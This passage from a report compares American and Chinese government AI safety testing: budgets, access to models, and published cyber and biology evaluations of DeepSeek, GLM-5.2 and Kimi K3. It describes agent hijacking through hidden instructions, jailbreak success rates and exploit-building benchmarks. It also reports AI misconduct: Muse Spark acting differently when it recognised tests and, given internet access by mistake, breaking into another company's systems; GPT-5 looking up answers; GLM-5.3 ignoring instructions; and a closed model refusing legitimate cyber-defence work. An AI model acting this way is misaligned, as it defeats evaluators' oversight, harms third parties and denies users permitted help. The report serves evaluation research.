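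The claim is plausible because evaluation mostly consists of running a finished model many times, and Chinese hardware is particularly weak at this. Huawei compensates for slower chips by linking thousands of them into one system. This works fairly well for training, but Graylin thinks it does much less to reduce the cost of each token a model produces. Adapting models to Huawei's chips also takes up engineers who could otherwise write or run tests.

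A developer still chooses how to divide the computing it has. Suppose it spends 1 per cent of its computing on safety tests, and the restrictions double the cost of each test. It could run the same tests by raising that share to 2 per cent. If it runs half as many instead, both the restrictions and its decision to keep the computing for training and paying customers have contributed to the reduction.

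Graylin finds that Chinese laboratories treat safety mainly as compliance and mostly neglect loss of control, which suggests that priorities matter more than chips. A chip shortage would not explain why a company tests thoroughly for politically sensitive answers but neglects loss of control. Those who blame the shortage also have a commercial interest in looser restrictions, although that does not make them wrong.

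More chips would not necessarily make China's models safer either. Developers could use them to train stronger models sooner, giving evaluators more to test in less time. The US government could reduce this risk by offering computing only for evaluation, for example through a cloud service that logs how researchers use it, but Chinese companies might hesitate to run their unreleased models on American machines.

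The claim may soon be testable. Triolo expects Chinese developers to have more domestic and foreign computing by the end of 2026, including Huawei's new Atlas 950 system, which links up to 8,192 chips. Whether they then test more for catastrophic capabilities would suggest how much the shortage had limited their testing.

The table gives the main figures for both countries. Some of the unknown ones may exist in Chinese-language budgets or internal documents.

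| Quantity | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Center's appropriation, fiscal 2024 to 2026 | $10 million a year | Official |
| Technology Modernization Fund loan | $10 million over fiscal 2025 and 2026 | Official |
| Money available to the center in fiscal 2026 | About $15 million | Estimated |
| White House request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | Official |
| House committee's recommendation for fiscal 2027 | Up to $15 million | Official |
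| Final appropriation for fiscal 2027 | Congress has not decided | Unknown |
| Cost of a fully equipped center | $84 million a year | Estimated |
| NIST's whole AI programme, fiscal 2026 | 93 positions | Official |
| Center's headcount | About 22 to 33 at IFP's rates | Estimated |
| Center's computing for evaluation | No figure | Unknown |
| NSA's spending on model tests | Secret | Unknown |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory's total staff and budget | No figure | Unknown |
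| Shanghai AI Laboratory's frontier safety staff and budget | No figure | Unknown |
| CAICT's total staff and budget | No figure | Unknown |
| CAICT's frontier safety staff and budget | No figure | Unknown |
| Computing for evaluation at either Chinese institution | No figure | Unknown |

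## How do the evaluators get access to models?

Five American developers let the Commerce Department's center test models before release, under voluntary agreements whose full texts have not been published. No Chinese developer appears to have a similar arrangement with Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT. Evaluators in either country can download the other's open-weight models. This helps American evaluators more, because Chinese developers publish the weights of more of their best models.

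### What each level of access can show

Anyone can ask a public chatbot for help with a weapon and see whether it refuses. This is a fair test of the safeguards an ordinary user meets. It reveals little about capability, because a person typing questions can't attach hacking tools to the model or repeat a test thousands of times.

A programming interface, or API, lets the evaluator's software send requests to the model, so the evaluator can automate a large set of biology questions or connect the model to a cyber range and let it work for hours. The public safeguards usually stay on, which makes low scores hard to interpret. A model that could solve 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks but refuses half of them at random scores 30 per cent, the same as a model that attempts every task but can solve only 30 per cent. Evaluators can count open refusals, but deliberately vague answers are harder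 to spot.

Refusals also hinder defenders. According to Kristy Loke, writing with Graylin and colleagues, a closed American model refused requests for help with cyber defence after OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face, and the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did the work instead. For capability tests, a developer can give evaluators a version of the model with reduced safeguards through the same kind of interface.

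An evaluator that downloads a model's weights can run the model on its own machines. The developer never sees the questions and can't set a deadline. The evaluator can also retrain the model to remove its refusals or sharpen a particular skill. A determined attacker would do the same with a published or stolen model, so retraining is the best way to estimate the worst such an attacker could do.

Internal training information includes the training data, the developer's own test results and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. An evaluator could search the data for leaked test questions, or compare checkpoints to find out when a model began to deceive its users. Triolo, Graylin and colleagues argue that evaluators need checkpoints, internal signals and knowledge of the model's architecture. This seems too demanding for capability tests, since AISI's Zero Energy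 test needed only a version with reduced safeguards. It is more reasonable for propensity tests, where the evaluator wants to know why a model behaved as it did.

An outside evaluator can notice that a model suspects it is being tested, but the developer is much better placed to find out whether the suspicion affected the score. The private evaluator Apollo Research found that Meta's Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model it had examined before. In a follow-up analysis described in its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, Meta found evidence that this had changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities.

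| Access | Questions it can answer | Questions it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public chat | Does the model refuse an ordinary user? | How capable is it with tools and many attempts? |
| Programming interface | How well does the public version do at cyber or biology tasks? | How much are refusals hiding? |
| Reduced safeguards | What can the model do when it doesn't refuse? | What could an attacker add by retraining it? |
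| Downloaded weights | What could an attacker who has the weights do? | Did test questions leak into training? |
| Internal training information | When and why did a skill or tendency appear? | How will the model behave in situations nobody has tested? |

An evaluator may have one kind of access without the kinds above it in the table. The Commerce center can have the weights of a Chinese model but know almost nothing about how it was trained, while a developer might explain its training to the center in detail without sharing the weights.

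### The five American agreements

The center, then called US AISI, announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit Lutnick's 2025 mandate and the AI Action Plan. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson described these partnerships as "ongoing" and said they "reflect updated MOUs". Memoranda of understanding (MOUs) usually record what two parties intend to do without legally binding them.

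The main public source on the terms is NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which is less than a page long.

| Subject | What NIST has announced | What remains unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Tests before public release and afterwards | How much notice and testing time the center gets |
| Safeguards | Developers "frequently" provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards | Whether a developer can decline, and for which risks |
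| Classified settings | The agreements support testing there | Who hosts the model, and which developers have taken part |
| Feedback | Evaluators from across government regularly give it through the TRAINS taskforce | Whether a developer has to respond |
| Depth | Evaluations and "targeted research" | Whether the center ever receives weights or training information |
| Publication | Nothing | Whether a developer can block or edit a report |

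The center's influence depends most on how long its engineers have with a new model. In a month they could build tools for it, repeat failed tests and check a surprising result, but in three days they could do little more than run existing tests. The June 2026 order's window of up to 30 days belongs to a separate scheme, and neither the center nor the White House has publicly explained how that scheme relates to the center's testing.

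The word "frequently" also shows that the center often, but not always, gets the version it needs for capability tests. To interpret a low score, a reader would need to know which version the center tested.

NIST stated in May that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased state-of-the-art models. That is about two a month since August 2024. NIST did not say what it counts as one evaluation. If the center counts cyber, biological and chemical tests of one model separately, 40 evaluations might cover fewer than 15 models.

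The provision for classified testing exists because the government can't send secret questions about weapons to a company's ordinary servers, and a company doesn't want to copy its most valuable product onto machines it doesn't control. Asia Society found that, as of the summer of 2026, only the Energy Department and its nuclear agency were regularly running classified tests, on Anthropic's models. For the other four developers, the provision may so far be only an option.

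The center is also looking for ways to test a model without either side revealing confidential information to the other. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the center began working with the nonprofit OpenMined in March 2026 on evaluation methods that keep data confidential. In principle, a protected computer could hold both the developer's weights and the government's questions and release only the scores. Someone would still need to check that the model on the computer was the one the developer planned to sell.

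Developers may share less if they come to doubt where their information goes. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had recently asked officials at the center to report informally to one of its offices. Companies signed agreements with a technical agency that cannot block their products. If the center's staff now also answer to political officials, a developer might hesitate to volunteer an awkward result, particularly after the order that took Fable 5 offline in June.

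### Has Meta joined?

As of early December 2026, Meta does not appear to have signed a testing agreement, although it may have done so without announcing it. In June, Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that the administration was pressing the company by email. Meta was then the only major American developer without an agreement, and it told Reuters it hoped "to sign the agreement soon". Amazon and Nvidia also train AI models, and neither is among the five.

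Meta does not seem to object to outside testing as such, since it has used both Apollo and the security company Irregular. Nolan described a cyber evaluation in which Irregular misconfigured the test environment, accidentally giving Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 internet access. The model then broke into another company's systems and made unauthorised changes. This is one risk of giving a model to more evaluators, since each needs an environment that can contain it.

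Meta has taken part in two other arrangements that are easy to confuse with the center's agreements. In August, it attended the White House meeting on the unpublished framework. It also helped create a separate accord between the White House and AI companies, which Mark Zuckerberg proposed at a state dinner for Xi Jinping and then drafted, according to Stan (2026), *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the center, did not sign the accord, and neither did Amazon.

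The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). These auditors will work for the developers and might get deeper access than the center does. But unless the terms require more, the government would learn only what the auditors or the companies chose to share.

### Testing Chinese models without asking

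The Commerce center has no agreements with Chinese developers, but it doesn't need them to evaluate many of their models. Companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu publish their models' weights, which the center can download and run on its own servers. It did this for its published evaluation of DeepSeek.

The center needs enough hardware to run the model. A model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory for the parameters alone. A server with eight 80-gigabyte chips has only 640, so the center would have to use several servers, newer chips or a compressed copy of the model, which might perform worse.

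Once the model is running, the center can do more with it than a developer would normally allow. It can remove the refusals, retrain the model on hacking tasks, look for backdoors and test the same model again a year later with better tools. In these respects, the center can test a Chinese open-weight model more thoroughly than an American closed one.

But the center can't start testing a Chinese model until the weights are public, so it can't warn the developer before release, and criminals can download the model on the same day. It also can't see anything the developer has kept back, such as a stronger internal model. And it can't learn from the weights how the developer's own app works, because the company may add filters, search tools or hidden instructions.

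Nolan pointed out that the August framework seems to exclude the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. This probably makes little difference to what the government knows about them, because Chinese companies were unlikely to volunteer their unreleased models to the NSA, and the center can test the released ones without any framework.

Closed Chinese models are harder to test. Alibaba has kept some of its models closed, apparently for business reasons. The center could use such a model through a public interface, but the safeguards would stay on and Alibaba would be able to read the questions. The center therefore couldn't ask classified questions, and even unclassified ones could show Alibaba which dangers American officials are investigating. A developer that recognised the center could also give it a different version of the model.

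The center's good access to Chinese models therefore depends on decisions in China. If developers there stopped releasing the weights of their best models, or Beijing barred the models' release abroad, the center would have access only through the public interface, and perhaps no access at all.

### Do Chinese developers share unreleased models?

No public evidence shows a Chinese developer giving unreleased models to Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT or another technical institute for tests of catastrophic capabilities. The CAC questions chatbots before launch, but mainly about political content. No published terms for CAICT's voluntary assessments appear to guarantee evaluators early access, reduced safeguards or a minimum testing period.

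Asia Society believes that CnAISDA has good relations with the leading Chinese laboratories, but has seen nothing like the close collaboration between government testers and developers that the Commerce center pioneered in the United States. Chinese technical institutes also do not appear to have built the links with cybersecurity, biosecurity and police bodies that would let them test models under classified conditions. Such links could exist in secret, but there is no sign of them at the institutes that publish safety research.

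Shanghai AI Laboratory has complete access to the models it trains, including every checkpoint. Its documented access to a rival's model is the same as the Commerce center's. It can download the weights after release or use the public interface. It may also learn about a rival's model informally, since engineers in a small field know one another and change jobs. But a developer could stop helping informally when a launch was close, so the laboratory might not see a dangerous model in time.

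State ownership might also give evaluators access to models. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, according to Graylin, and central and local governments are seeking shares in other AI companies. A shareholder can ask for a safety test, or for a technical institute to see a model early. There is no public sign that the Chinese state has used its shares this way, and local officials usually care more about jobs, tax revenue and innovation. Loke expects Beijing to keep exploring pre-release testing for open-weight models, which would require someone to receive the models before the public does.

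### How Chinese evaluators reach American models

OpenCompass, the Shanghai laboratory's testing platform, covers both closed and open models. Chinese evaluators can download the weights of American open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama family, and do everything with them that the Commerce center does with DeepSeek's. The strongest American models are closed, and their developers' rules restrict Chinese evaluators' access.

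OpenAI began blocking API traffic from mainland China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they are based. An evaluator in Beijing could still ask a foreign university to run the questions, or buy access from a reseller. It would be hard to tell whether a reseller's answers came from the advertised model, because an unscrupulous reseller could substitute a cheaper one or add its own instructions.

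An evaluator who does gain access still faces the safeguards applied to public users. A long series of questions about pathogens or malware looks much like an attack, and the developer may suspend the account. When a Chinese institute reports that a closed American model did badly on a dangerous task, the score may therefore reflect refusals more than a lack of skill. Refusals affect its results for Chinese open-weight models less, so comparisons between the two groups need care.

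Governments add further obstacles. BAAI is on the US Entity List. It can still download weights that are already public, and lawyers disagree about whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, but a cautious company would probably refuse its business. For 18 days in June, nobody could use Fable 5, including Chinese evaluators working from abroad. China's internet controls also block ChatGPT.

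| Model | Commerce center | Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT |
|---|---|---|
| American, unreleased | Five developers, by agreement | No known access |
| American, closed | Often with reduced safeguards | Public interface, if they can get an account |
| American or Chinese, open-weight | Weights | Weights |
| Chinese, closed | Public interface | Public interface; any deeper access is undocumented |
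| Chinese, unreleased | No known access | Shanghai's own models; no known access to others |

### The dispute over access

Asia Society reports that Chinese researchers have argued that nobody can meaningfully assess a system's safety without access to it. The difference between a public interface and a version without safeguards shows that they are right on the technical point. China also has a legitimate interest in whether American models are safe. A criminal could misuse an American model to attack a Chinese hospital as easily as an American one, and Chinese officials have little reason to accept an American company's assurances about its own product.

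American officials may hear the same argument as a demand for sensitive technology. They already accuse China of stealing intellectual property and hacking American infrastructure, and they worry about distillation.

How much technology an evaluation would transfer depends on the evaluator's level of access. A test through an ordinary interface transfers fairly little. Asking 1,000 questions ten times each takes 10,000 exchanges with the model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, some 1,600 times as many. The smallest of the three alleged campaigns, DeepSeek's, involved about 150,000. A developer could cap an evaluator's use well below that number. Long tests with agents carry a greater risk of transfer, because each attempt can produce a detailed record of how the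 model solved a hard problem.

A version with reduced safeguards reveals little about how to build a model, but it gives whoever controls it a powerful hacking tool during the test. The American worry is almost reason enough not to share weights, because a Chinese institute that received them would have the whole product, and no one could verify a promise to delete the files. Training information might be even more valuable, since it could help a competitor build the next model.

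American officials can freely examine the internals of the best Chinese open-weight models, while Chinese evaluators can test the best American models only from the outside, without their weights. China can argue that this is unequal, but its developers published their weights by choice, largely for commercial reasons, and not in exchange for anything. China's commerce ministry has also proposed controls on exporting the largest models, which suggests that it too considers weights worth protecting. The argument for access would be more persuasive if Beijing required its own developers to open their unreleased models to a Chinese evaluator.

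China has its own reasons for mistrust. The more closely American laboratories work with their government, the more they look to Beijing like part of the American security state. Reports that the NSA uses Mythos to search for weaknesses in Chinese networks can only strengthen that impression. Asia Society warns that the two governments could talk past each other if one treats AI safety mainly as cyber defence while the other keeps asking for access to the systems.

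## What have US government tests found?

By May 2026 the Commerce Department's center had completed more than 40 evaluations, but NIST's list of the center's publications included only four test reports. Every report since 2025 has been about Chinese models. These reports put leading Chinese models roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones. The latest reports also show that such models will work on exploits, the code that turns a software flaw into an attack, without refusing. The reports contain far less on biological weapons, and no tests for chemical weapons or loss of control.

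### What the center has published

The first two reports came from joint pre-deployment tests with the British institute in late 2024. According to AISI, the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1.

| Published | Model | What the center tested |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (Anthropic) | Cyber, biology, software development, safeguards |
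| December 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | Cyber, biology, software development |
| 30 September 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (DeepSeek) | Cyber and general skills, hijacking, jailbreaks, political narratives, cost, adoption |
| 1 May 2026 | V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | Cyber and general skills, cost |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Cyber and general skills, hijacking, cyber and biology safeguards |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot), jointly with AISI | Cyber skills and safeguards |

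NIST also posted a notice about GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, between late August and mid-October 2026.

If each report counts as one evaluation, the public had seen about a tenth of the center's evaluations by May. Many of the others presumably concerned American models that developers had lent the center. Developers have good reason to keep results on unreleased models confidential, but less reason once the models are on sale. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* noted in May that the government had not disclosed which benchmarks its TRAINS taskforce would use.

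Some findings on American products have instead come out through the companies, including a good example of what government testing can contribute. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI chose to disclose that its work with NIST had uncovered two new vulnerabilities in its systems. A skilled attacker could have taken control of the computers that OpenAI's agent was using in a session and impersonated the user on any website where the user had logged in. OpenAI's engineers at first considered the flaws useless because of other defences, but researchers then found that they could get past those defences by combining the flaws with a known way of hijacking AI agents.

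### DeepSeek's models in 2025

The center's first report on Chinese models compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than V3.1.

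The center also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent works for the attacker instead of its user. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. Agents that used R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, followed such instructions 12 times as often, on average, as agents that used frontier American models. The ratio doesn't show how common the failure was, because rates of 1 and 12 per cent would give the same ratio as rates of 5 and 60 per cent.

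When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. This is strong evidence that R1-0528's safeguards are weak, but the model may still be bad at helping with an attack.

The rest of the report had little to do with catastrophic capabilities. It found that one American model cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025.

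### How nine benchmarks became an eight-month lag

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. This estimate depends on several choices.

The center ran V4 on nine benchmarks in five domains. It weighted the domains equally, and the benchmarks equally within each domain. The table shows the resulting weights, and the scores are percentages of tasks solved.

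| Benchmark | Skill | Weight | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 20% | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 20% | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software | 10% | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 10% | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science problems | 10% | 79 | 72 | 74 |
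| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 10% | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | School competition maths | 6.7% | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition maths | 6.7% | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | School competition maths | 6.7% | 99 | 94 | 96 |

To combine these results, the center used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

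p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability θ equals a task's difficulty δ succeeds half the time. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), so a given difference in ability between two models multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. The center estimates the abilities and difficulties together, choosing the values that best fit all the results. Its main chart is based on 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including older ones.

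It then put the abilities on a scale like chess Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 means about 14 times the odds (10^(460/400)). On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

The raw percentages look closer than a factor of 14 suggests, because most benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. For example, V4 might have chances of 91, 50 and 9 per cent on a benchmark's three tasks, for an average of 50 per cent. Multiplying its odds on each task by 14 gives GPT-5.5 chances of 99, 93 and 59 per cent, for an average of 84 per cent. Judged by these averages, GPT-5.5's odds would seem only about five times as good as V4's, which is roughly the gap on the hacking puzzles.

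The last step converts points into time. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so the center put the lag at eight months. If GPT-5.5 represents the American frontier of April 2026, that frontier rose roughly 460 points in those eight months, or 57 a month. At that rate, the statistical uncertainty in V4's score, 28 points either way, equals only about two weeks of progress.

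The choice of benchmarks matters far more. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then two months old. On the center's tests, V4 beat Opus 4.6 in FrontierScience and all three maths competitions, but scored far below it on the hacking puzzles, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, which together carry half the weight. An evaluator who gave maths most of the weight would have found almost no lag.

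The center had fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't have picked the ones that made V4 look worst. Two of the three tests on which V4 lost heavily use private questions, which suggests that contamination or training aimed at well-known benchmarks had raised its scores elsewhere. This can't be the whole explanation, because V4 also did badly on the hacking puzzles, which come from a public website.

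The cyber result also deserves some caution. The center ran V4 on only some of the 285 puzzles and estimated the full score of 32 per cent with its statistical model, so a fifth of the total weight depends on an estimate. It also capped each attempt at one million "weighted tokens", though a patient attacker could allow a model much more. A token the model writes counts in full, a new token it reads counts as 0.23, and every token it reads, including repeats, adds another 0.02. An attempt in which the agent wrote 400,000 tokens, read 500,000 new ones and read 20 million in total would use 915,000 weighted tokens.

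The lag also doesn't measure danger, because a model eight months behind the frontier might still be capable enough to help with a serious attack. The report has no threshold for that level of capability.

### GLM-5.2

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is the center's most detailed report of the year and has the most on safeguards. It describes GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

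| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |

ExploitBench is the most informative of these tests for catastrophic misuse. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It can earn up to 16 flags, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code on the target. Because the patch points to the flaw, the test measures how well a model can exploit a known weakness, not whether it can discover one. Attackers use published patches this way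 against people who haven't updated their software.

The center judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and its overall skills similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The center had changed its tests since April, when it measured a gap of eight months, so the smaller figure may not mean that China had narrowed the gap. The new tests left out abstract reasoning, where V4 had done badly. GLM-5.2 and V4 also scored within a couple of points of each other on PortBench, SWE-Bench and both science tests.

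#### Its safeguards

The center first gave GLM-5.2 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as building a payload or carrying out sabotage. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, and still refused most when the testers added the best of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed.

The testers then ran the model as an agent on ten ExploitBench tasks without telling it that the exploits were for a crime, and it refused none of them. A user can therefore get help with much of the same work by not mentioning a malicious purpose. Developers can't easily prevent this, because honest security researchers make the same requests.

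In biology, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than other Chinese models but many more than the American ones, and its answers contained more relevant detail. The center graded whether the model complied and how detailed its answers were, but not whether they were correct, so the result doesn't show whether they would help anyone make a weapon.

GLM-5.2 did better in the hijacking tests. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked against it. When an automated system kept generating new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

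All these tests used the model as Z.ai published it. The center did not remove GLM-5.2's refusals or retrain it for hacking or biology, although a determined attacker could do both. The center acknowledged that its safeguard results are therefore a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The latest joint exercise with the British institute covered Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The two institutes released their findings on 23 July, before the weights were due. They ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how K3 was hosted.

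*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. K3 never reached the final stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The institutes also used The Last Ones, an older AISI cyber range with 32 attack steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 completed 17 steps, GLM-5.2 completed 11, and the leading American models completed 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven of theirs. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it initial access. But the range has no active defenders, does not penalise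 a model for setting off alarms, and contains an attack route that its builders deliberately included.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. For an open-weight model, the one success in ten matters more than the safeguards' failure, because an attacker can keep trying.

The next Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was stronger still. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced the model on 14 August but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Z.ai said it was doing so because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. The decision to delay the release over a catastrophic capability was apparently voluntary.

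Two evaluators outside the American government have since confirmed much of what Z.ai said about GLM-5.3. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported that Japan's AI Safety Institute found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits. The security company Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. The center's detailed reports on Chinese models have not covered propensities such as this one.

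### The center's work on methods

The center has published more about how to test models than about what its tests of American models found.

Even the few cases of cheating the center found in its own logs could distort a score. GPT-5 looked up solutions to three of Cybench's 40 tasks, which could have raised its score by up to 7.5 percentage points. The center's newer tests should be somewhat harder to cheat on. PortBench's tasks are secret, and ExploitBench awards flags for specific achievements, so a model can't get full marks just by making a program hang.

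In a second line of work, on statistics, NIST AI 800-3 argues that evaluators should state which statistical model they use to analyse their results. The choice can change how certain a score appears. Suppose a model exploits the same 13 of 41 flaws every time it takes a test. Its score is always 32 per cent, so the figure has no error as a measure of its performance on those 41 flaws. But if the evaluator wants to know how the model would do on similar flaws in general, the 41 are only a sample, and the standard error is about 7 percentage points.

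In the center's July assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9. In its joint report six days later, the same model scored 24 per cent on the same benchmark. The difference is nearly three times the stated error and probably reflects some change in the setup. It suggests that small gaps between models on this test are less meaningful than the error bars imply.

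Item response theory makes the strong assumption that each model has a single ability, so a model that is better at maths must also be better at hacking. V4 doesn't fit that assumption, because it beat Opus 4.6 at maths and lost to it at hacking. The center partly dealt with this in the GLM-5.2 report by calculating a separate score for cyber tasks. This score is more useful than the overall one for decisions about catastrophic risk.

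#### Measuring uplift

On 24 November, the center announced the newest guidance, a draft on uplift numbered SP 2400-801, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The published reports measure only what a model does on its own or whether it agrees to help, so uplift studies could fill a large gap, especially on biological weapons.

In the simplest design, the evaluator randomly divides volunteers into two groups, gives one group the model and compares how many in each complete a harmless task that requires similar skills. Such studies need a lot of people. Suppose 12 of 30 volunteers succeed with the model and 6 of 30 without it. The measured uplift is 20 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −3 to 43, so the model may not have helped. The evaluator would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance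 of detecting a true uplift of that size. The developer may release a stronger model while the evaluator is still recruiting and training them.

### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order that set up the NSA's classified benchmark, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the Journal's account, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and a White House spokeswoman told it only that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

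Officials worried that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That is a reason to withhold some details, but the center could still publish its conclusions without them. Rivalry may also have played a part. Some officials complained that the president's order gave a new group work the center was already doing.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. He wrote that published findings help other researchers and the companies that build and test models (Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's new role but wanted the center to work alongside the agency and to publish "to the extent possible". He also praised the center for showing how Chinese models compare with American ones, so that businesses can avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms". *Budd Calls for CAISI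 to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) presented the request as a way to maintain America's competitive edge.

The pause was short for Chinese models. The center finished its GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July, less than six weeks after the reported instruction (CAISI, 2026). The Kimi K3 report followed within a week. Either the instruction applied only to American models, or somebody relaxed it. Nobody seems to have publicly announced that it had ended.

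As of early December 2026, the center has not resumed publishing reports on American models. The last report on NIST's list with an American model as its main subject covers o1 and dates from December 2024, about 18 months before the center was told to stop.

The reports on Chinese models still include some results for American ones. The public GLM-5.2 report, for example, shows how well Mythos Preview writes browser exploits with its outer safeguards switched off. Secrecy is therefore a weak explanation for the lack of separate reports on American models, at least for overall scores. The reports on Chinese models don't show how well the American models' safeguards against biological misuse held up before release, or whether the center advised a developer to wait.

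The center has also continued to publish guidance. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that bypass their operators' controls. They include preserving evidence, shutting down the unwanted activity, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The document shows that the center and the NSA can work together in public on loss of control, but it contains no test results.

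### Do the reports serve competition?

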